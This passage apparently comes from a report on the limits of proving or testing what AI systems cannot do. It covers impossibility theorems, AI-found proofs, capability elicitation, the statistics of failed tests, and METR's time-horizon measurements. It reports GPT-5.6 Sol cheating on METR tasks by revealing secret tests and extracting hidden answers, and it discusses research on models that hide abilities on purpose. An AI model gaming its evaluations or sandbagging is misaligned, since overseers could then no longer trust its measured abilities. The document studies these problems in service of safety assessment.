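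Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, it is 1%. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be small, and it can shrink as situations get longer, provided it shrinks no faster than the inverse of some polynomial. The engineer therefore only has to do slightly better than guessing. The result looks so strong because the "Ingenia theorem" states that even this task is intractable.

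The proof starts from another problem that researchers already knew to be intractable. Someone receives a stream of labelled data and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which is true. A good enough learning method would solve it, because running the method on the data would show whether the resulting program beat chance. Since the problem is intractable, no such method can exist.

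Michael Guerzhoy objects that the claim and the proof use the word "data" differently. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows that the claim is about data on human behaviour, but the proof needs a learner that can learn from any data a fast program could generate. Some of that data is hopeless to learn from, such as the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour, however, has a great deal of structure, such as the rules a person follows when playing chess.

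Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. Every step works as before, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. The mistake is like calling a particular SAT formula unsolvable because SAT is NP-hard.

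This objection seems decisive against the proof, but Guerzhoy leaves open the possibility that human behaviour could be intractable to learn. Proving that would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of every real learning method, which may happen to suit the data. One could try to save the theorem by picking out an unlearnable part of human behaviour. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no learner that lacks the key can predict the result. But Guerzhoy remarks that failing to predict the result is not an interesting limit on intelligence.

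### Must language models hallucinate?

People usually say a language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a broader definition. They assume that a computable function *f* gives the correct answer to every input, and count any output that differs from *f*'s as a hallucination. They prove that a computable model used as a general problem solver cannot avoid hallucinating.

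The argument resembles Turing's. We can list the models as *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, and the possible inputs as *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. We can then define *f* so that its answer to *s*₁ differs from *h*₁'s, its answer to *s*₂ differs from *h*₂'s, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input, regardless of its design, training data or prompts.

The theorem rules out a model that is right about everything computable. It does not show that a model must make mistakes on the questions people ask, because *f* was chosen to disagree with the models, and the infinite set of inputs on which a model fails may contain almost nothing that users type. A lookup table, for example, can name the capital of every country without a mistake. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but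 argue that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes.

Cossio (2025) argues in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that, because the theorem shows a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations, developers need outside aids such as document search and human review. These aids are useful, but the theorem is a poor argument for them. A model combined with a fixed collection of documents is still a computable system, so the same construction produces an *f* that it gets wrong.

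In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues dispute that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. For example, a system could answer questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never states a falsehood. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, it still hallucinates every time it abstains, because "I don't know" does not match the ground-truth function *f*.

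So the two sides mostly disagree about a definition. No system can answer every question correctly, but a system can avoid false statements by declining some questions. How many it would have to decline is an empirical question that the theorem does not help answer.

### AI systems are proving new bounds

Test results are getting worse at showing what AI systems cannot do, but mathematical bounds have become easier to establish because AI systems now find the proofs. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a single unreleased model on 6 October 2026. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing.

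One of those manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown whole numbers, counted around a clock face with *p* hours. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy, because you can choose a value for one unknown and work out the others from it. If only 99% can hold at once, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard for large enough *p*, according to an abstract by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz that Scott Aaronson's blog post *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) reproduces.

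The result affects many problems in which the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Now that the conjecture has been proved, we know that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P equals NP.

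On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the result through two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 table, each formula has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A well-known shortcut avoids this work for the determinant. The new theorem shows that any method of computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

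This hard bound does not depend on an unproved assumption, but it holds only for a restricted kind of method. A real computer can also read the individual digits of numbers or compute an approximate answer. The theorem does not rule out a fast method that does either, and P versus NP remains open.

Some of the new results both prove a limit and give a method that reaches it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 2.25. The schoolbook method needs about *n*³. OpenAI's model found a method that achieves the lower exponent and proved that no method can improve on it. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in running a neural network, so this limit applies to AI systems themselves. It is not yet a practical limit, because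 nobody has found a case in which the new method is faster on real machines.

It is easy to read too much into bounds like these. Another AI system proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, which rules out one kind of large quantum speedup for yes-or-no questions about random data. Some commentators then claimed that quantum computers no longer had any advantage. Aaronson points out that the theorem doesn't affect their best-known advantage, which is in factoring large numbers.

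### Bounds that rest on assumptions

Many bounds that people rely on hold only if some conjecture is true. An important example was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and a colleague proposed around 1999. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a version of SAT with three variables per clause, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies in computer science and biology depend on it.

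In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's method takes time that grows roughly as exp(*n*/√log *n*), which is slower than any true exponential. Older theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then this problem is hard" are still true, but they no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that researchers will have to revise the limits they derived from the hypothesis.

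The practical effect is much smaller. For a formula with 1,000 variables, the expression above comes to about 10¹⁶⁵ steps, ignoring constant factors, which is more than any computer will ever take. NP-hardness also remains a limit, because the new method still does not run in polynomial time.

Expert opinion had been an unreliable guide to both conjectures. Most researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though Williams was a prominent sceptic. Many doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, and *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) quotes a researcher working on it who said some colleagues thought it would eventually be refuted.

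Encryption is the most important limit that rests on assumptions. It works because certain problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, seem too hard for an eavesdropper to solve, but nobody has proved that they are. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that encryption is secure, because a cipher's typical keys must be hard to break, and NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard.

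Current methods of proof are nowhere near able to show that a cipher is hard to break. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a result that Williams and Or Zamir noticed inside OpenAI's work on matrices. It shows that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list of *n* items for duplicates must grow slightly faster than *n*, though the argument has not yet been fully verified by a proof checker. Williams calls the problem "almost a black hole" for researchers since the early 1970s. If it took half a century to show that such a simple task needs slightly more than *n* gates, a proof that breaking a cipher needs 2¹⁰⁰ of them is a long way off.

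In August 2026 an OpenAI model proved that even a rough answer is hard to find for a problem close to cryptography. The problem is to find the point in a regular, many-dimensional grid that is nearest to a given location. Aaronson lists the result in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, is glad that the proof needs no conjecture like Unique Games. The security of some newer ciphers depends on related problems, but those problems involve special grids and allow much rougher answers, so the theorem does not show that these ciphers are secure.

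On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models from each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and saw no immediate threat to the public. Before the discovery, a defender of the affected algorithms could have cited experts' long, unsuccessful efforts to break them. Those efforts were good evidence of security, but they showed only that nobody had found an attack. The discovery improved the best known attack on algorithms that already had these weaknesses.

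AI developers depend on encryption too, for example to protect their models' weights. A safety case that treats a cipher as unbreakable therefore includes the assumption that attackers, and now AI systems, won't find a way to break it.

### Which of these results would exclude a harm?

Limits that apply to all computers cannot rule out anything people have already done with computers. Criminals have hacked hospitals and power companies, so no general theorem about computation prevents an AI system from doing the same. Rice's theorem may even favour the attacker, because it implies that no general method can find every flaw in every program, as a defender would like to do, while an intruder needs to find only one.

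The hallucination theorems do not do much to rule out dangerous systems either, because a model that is sometimes wrong can still be dangerous when its user can check the output. Even if its proof were repaired, the Ingenia theorem would be about imitating people in general, and a system could design a pathogen or take over a network without being human-like.

A few results do rule out something definite. If two people share a random secret key that is as long as their message, use it once and keep it hidden, an eavesdropper with the encrypted text learns nothing about the message beyond its length. This scheme, called the one-time pad, has been proved secure without relying on any unproved assumption. The proof would hold against any AI system, however capable, because the encrypted text does not contain the information. The theorem does not rule out the system stealing the key or persuading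 one of the two people to reveal it.

The TC⁰ result comes closest to helping with a current safety measure, chain-of-thought monitoring, because it gives a principled reason why long sequential reasoning might need written steps. But it applies only to designs without hidden loops and rests on an unproved assumption about TC⁰. It also concerns tasks whose size grows without limit, whereas a plan for sabotage may need only a few dozen steps. An assessor would need a bound for a particular model, for instance that a plan of more than 30 dependent steps takes at least 200 written words. Researchers have begun to prove minimum lengths of this kind for standard algorithmic problems.

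To extend such proofs to real harms, someone would have to define each harm as exactly as mathematicians define a permutation task. "Break this cipher" can be defined that way, but nobody has managed it for "help an amateur make a pathogen" or "mislead the people overseeing the project".

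## Can a failed test show that a model lacks a capability?

Theorems don't rule out most of the harms that worry assessors, so assessors rely mainly on tests. A failed test can show that one way of using a model rarely works. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, an assessor also needs a reason to think that the method would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Tests alone cannot prove that the method would have done so, which is why Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations give only lower bounds on capability. But some failed tests are much stronger evidence than others, and assessors can often calculate how much stronger.

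### How a better method changes the score

Barnett and Thiergart's main example, from 2024, involves CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark that included programs with buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of a block of memory. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, scored 5%. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt this kind of hacking.

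Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would exploit the flaw, without first writing out its reasoning or running the program. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave models a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts, with up to 16 steps per attempt. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% with one attempt at each task and 100% with ten.

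Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this ability. After 20 attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo had reached only 20%, all of it partial credit for inputs of about the right length. None of the four models Glazunov and Brand tested produced a full solution with that prompt.

Small details of the new set-up also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 26% in Naptime after 20 attempts. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, it scored up to 72%. The gains were smaller on a harder set of memory flaws, from which they had removed an accidental shortcut. GPT-4 Turbo's score on that set rose from 32% to 55% with 20 attempts.

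Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo show similar effects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

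OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from a scaffold that preserves reasoning in this way. Custom scaffolds may add far more. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.2% for that model, while Strands Agents, which makes agent software, got 99.95% from the same model with its own scaffold. The two runs may have used different games, so the gap shows only roughly how much the scaffold contributed.

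*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, testing three scaffolds with each of five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Contrary to Starace's advance prediction, the choice of scaffold did not matter less for stronger models. On the harder tasks, it changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. One of the scaffolds also had different web tools, so scaffold structure may not explain the whole gap. This hardly matters to an assessor, because an attacker can change the tools as well.

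### When a score stops rising

Testers can also raise the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set this limit well above the usual level. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 points on average. The gain was about as large on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. It was only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, and HealthBench, which tests medical conversations.

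The extra attempts need not be expensive. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models, although almost any attacker could have paid for the longer runs.

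A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat score may also be below the model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models they tried on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. This is some evidence that a larger budget used in the same way would not help, but they warn that a different scaffold or a different way of using the tokens might. In the buffer-overflow tests, Glazunov and Brand expected scores with the original prompt to level off at around 50% however often they repeated it, yet GPT-4 Turbo could reach 100% with tools.

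### Cheap improvements after training

An attacker who can modify a model has still more options. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after the main training and compares them by their "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well with a technique as it would without the technique if trained with computation *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

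For example, researchers made Toolformer by fine-tuning a language model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation used to train the original model. Toolformer then outperformed GPT-3 on some tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

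Most of the techniques in the review had gains above five, and some above twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, and 1% of that is $500,000. Very few organisations could have trained GPT-4, but many could afford to improve a model like it if they had the weights.

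These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, which mostly tested each technique on tasks where it was likely to help. They also do not know how far the gains add up when techniques are combined. Still, a developer that tests a model on release day cannot include techniques that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protective measures when a model's abilities are still somewhat below the dangerous level.

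### Can further training recover a hidden ability?

It is hard to study how often testers miss abilities, because they usually do not know what they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. In one experiment, they trained a capable programming model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when it did not. They then tried to recover the full ability without using the password. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

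Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one kind of mathematics problem also unlocked the other kinds, and training on one subject often unlocked others even when each had its own password.

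Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well, and performance usually stayed well below the hidden level no matter how many they used. Testers would face this problem with a model that is better than any human expert, because nobody could write demonstrations as good as the model's best work. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a type of security flaw that no human has discovered, so testers have no examples of it to train the model on.

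Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the correct ones. This requires a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. It often worked for programming, where the locked model was sometimes right. It worked much less well for mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, because the model produced so few correct answers to reward. A failure after this kind of training may therefore mean only that the model never produced a good answer during training.

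The password experiments probably make hidden abilities look easier to recover than they would be in practice, because the lock follows a simple rule and the researchers trained the strong behaviour directly. In a small-scale version, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which a team tried to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Training recovered hidden abilities there too, but the paper cautions that this may be harder with models that hold back because of their own goals. Researchers have since tried to make hidden abilities harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a password-locked model whose training also alters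 its internal activity when the password is missing.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts with one method, each with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers all of them safely, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A service that received a million similar requests could still give about 5,700 harmful answers without exceeding that limit.

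The limit applies only to the method and kind of prompt the tester used. The zero full solutions from the original buffer-overflow prompt would support a low limit for that prompt, but they don't help estimate what GPT-4 Turbo can do with a debugger. The attempts also have to be independent, and many benchmarks contain variants of the same few prompts. Kaur gives a correction for this. With 25 variants of each prompt and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

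An assessor also wants to know how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's rate of harmful answers, a higher rate *p*₁ and a lower, acceptable rate *p*₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it under the higher rate divided by the chance of getting it under the lower one:

Λ = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

The assessor multiplies the odds of the higher rate by this number. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

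A model with a rate of 0.001 would give 520 clean answers about 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.0005 about 77% of the time. The clean result is therefore almost no evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. The likelihood ratio is about 0.77, so an assessor who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 44% chance instead of 50%.

It would be much stronger evidence about a more common behaviour. The table uses Kaur's method to compare each of several rates with a rate half as high, starting from even odds each time.

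| Higher rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 prompts | Odds of the higher rate after a clean result | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 1 to 14 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1 to 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1 to 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1 to 1.003 | 460,514 |

If the higher rate is 1 in 100, even a single harmful answer among the 520 would be evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average and the lower one between two and three. So some clean results are informative. For example, a few hundred varied conversations without an insult are good evidence that a chatbot does not often insult its users.

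For very rare behaviours, enlarging the benchmark soon becomes impractical. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a plausible maximum. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, just halving the odds would take about 139,000 prompts. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons is this rare, because nobody has measured it well. But rarity offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can reuse and share it.

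All these comparisons are between rates for a particular procedure. They do not test whether another procedure could get the model to produce the output, and a clean run is almost no evidence that none could, as Kaur's earlier point about odds implied. For the same reason, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against carelessly comparing attack success rates from different tests. A model that resists one attempt per prompt is not necessarily safer than a model that sometimes fails when attackers get fifty attempts.

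### Would the test have found the ability?

A more skilled test can provide much more evidence than a large set of fixed prompts. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test succeeds if the dangerous ability is present, and *q*₀ the chance that it appears to succeed if the ability is absent, for instance because of a scoring error. A failed test then multiplies the odds that the ability is present by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

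Suppose a red team succeeds 90% of the time when the ability is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. If the team fails, the odds that the ability is present fall by a factor of nine, since 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. An assessor who started at 50% should now put the chance that it is present at 10%. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, so the failure provides log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits. At the harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same amount of evidence.

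A test with a high success rate can still be uninformative. If the red team also reported success against 85% of harmless models, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Assessors also have to count a hundred prompts from one team as a single trial if the team adjusts each prompt in response to the last. A second trial requires a different team to start from scratch.

The 90% is the hardest number to justify. Kaur recommends measuring it with a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. As a positive control, a developer could give a password-locked model to testers who do not know the password and count how often they recover the ability.

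If the real model's ability is harder to find than the one in the control, the calculation will be too optimistic. Suppose the red team would succeed only 30% of the time instead of 90%. Its failure then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which is about as weak as the evidence from the 520 clean prompts in the earlier example. There is also no positive control for an ability that no existing model has. Failed tests can therefore give reasonable support to the claim that a new model lacks an ability found in some other model, but much less to the claim that it lacks an entirely new one.

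Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough testing could, in principle, rule out misuse by people, provided the testers are better than the attackers at getting dangerous results from the model. A developer can help the testers by giving them a version without safety training and letting them fine-tune it. They lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. Such testing also does not rule out harm from an AI system that acts on its own goals, because the system might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

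Testers can learn more from failures if they measure how close each one came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using the probabilities that a model assigns to outputs. For example, a model may nearly always refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas, but still have a small chance *p* of giving a useful answer. They converted each request's *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. By extending the line, they could forecast how likely the most dangerous request in a much larger set was to get a useful answer.

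In one study, 86% of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to estimate the risk from 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This method partly solves the problem of rare behaviours, because a probability contains more information than a pass or a fail. But the small and large sets came from the same automated source, so the forecasts do not cover an attacker who invents a different kind of request. The method also requires testers to specify in advance what a harmful answer would contain.

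### Do easier abilities give warning of dangerous ones?

Many developers hope to find a precursor to a dangerous ability, an easier skill that models acquire first. If the dangerous ability always came later, a developer could rule it out, with some margin to spare, when a model failed a proper test of the easier skill.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers have no good grounds for relying on precursor tests to rule out a dangerous ability. A suitable precursor has to exist, and the gap between the two abilities has to be wide enough for testers to notice the precursor before the dangerous ability appears. If the gap is small, a model could cross it between two rounds of testing. Both abilities could also appear together, for instance if a new scaffold improves both. A model that narrowly fails several component tasks might also learn the missing skills from material in its prompt while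 working.

Evidence from cybersecurity partly supports the hope, since easier abilities have generally come first. In March 2026, AISI reported that the leading models could often complete apprentice-level hacking tasks but only occasionally those requiring ten years' experience. The progression has been a much less reliable guide to timing. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed even the faster trend. A developer who expected a margin of one doubling to last eight months would have had less than five.

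A margin can also disappear without a new model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80% of the time. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the task length the leading models could handle rose from about 2 hours to about 14. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that increase equals about 13 months of progress.

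Models also don't acquire abilities in a strict order. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A developer that sees a precursor ability has good reason to prepare safeguards, but a model that fails the easier test may still pass the harder one. GPT-5.6 Sol did this when it got past intrusion detection but not a firewall that an older model had evaded.

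## Why is the upper end of AI capability getting harder to measure?

AISI's hacking figures use the same kind of measure as a well-known chart from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The method needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. During 2026 METR began to run out of tasks that the leading models can't do, and several other problems have made its results harder to interpret.

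### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks range from factual questions that take a few seconds to programming jobs that take about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task of about eight hours, in which people speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting part of it for graphics chips.

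METR then gives a model the same tasks, along with tools and a scaffold, and runs it six times on each. A program scores every run as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log[*p*(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*))] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

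*p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A larger *α* means a more capable model, and *β* sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. The left side is zero at a 50% chance, so the time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). For example, if *α* is 4, *β* is 0.5 and *t* is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same model would succeed on about 38% of tasks twice that long.

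METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the time horizon as how long an AI agent can work alone, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. A model also fails many tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

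### What happens when a model solves nearly every task

Suppose a test suite has six tasks, which take people 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and a model attempts each once. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fix the slope so that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a horizon of *h* then solves a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). The table shows the best-fitting horizon and its 95% confidence interval for each of three invented models.

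| Tasks solved | Best-fitting horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The 1-, 2- and 4-hour tasks | 5.7 hours | 0.8 to 38 hours |
| All except the 32-hour task | 43 hours | 5.6 to about 900 hours |
| All six | No finite value | 24 hours or more, with no upper limit |

When a model solves all six tasks, the estimate of its horizon has no upper limit, because a longer horizon always fits the results better. A model with a 32-hour horizon would solve all six 22% of the time, compared with 83% for a 320-hour horizon and 98% for a 3,200-hour horizon. In the case where the model failed only the 32-hour task, that failure alone keeps the upper limit finite.

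METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its tasks and results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. In the example with one failure, about a third of the samples would leave out the 32-hour task, and each of those would give an unlimited horizon.

METR's real suite is much larger, but it has the same weakness at the top. In January 2026 METR enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The new tasks lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but stronger models soon undid most of that gain.

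| Model | METR's result | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs with cheating | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
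| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | June 2026 | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the suite can measure |

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate from 14.5 hours, the figure Becker recalled, to 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the intervals suggest, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. But the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap so much that nobody could say with confidence how much progress was made between them.

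When METR published the Mythos result, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the test suite it used. It had also tested an early version of the model. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that the version Anthropic launched in April did better on some of AISI's hacking tests. The paper uses Anthropic's own capability index to forecast a time horizon of about 40 hours for the launch version, well beyond what METR could have measured reliably.

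### Cheating

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary for a different reason, which is that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

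METR normally scores runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours for Sol. That is probably too low if Sol could have done some of the tasks without cheating. Scoring the runs as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Discarding them seems fairer, but it loses data from several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about Sol's limits. Without that data, the upper limit of the estimate rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

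METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. This judgement was reasonable, but it was a forecast, and it could miss a model that had jumped ahead of the trend, which is the case an assessor most needs to catch. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

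A developer can reduce cheating by closing loopholes and rewording instructions, and METR thinks its own prompts may have affected how often models cheated. But each new long task is a complicated piece of software with its own loopholes, and stronger models are better at finding them. METR checks suspicious runs by hand, which adds to the one to two weeks an evaluation already takes.

### METR's update of November 2026

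On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set.

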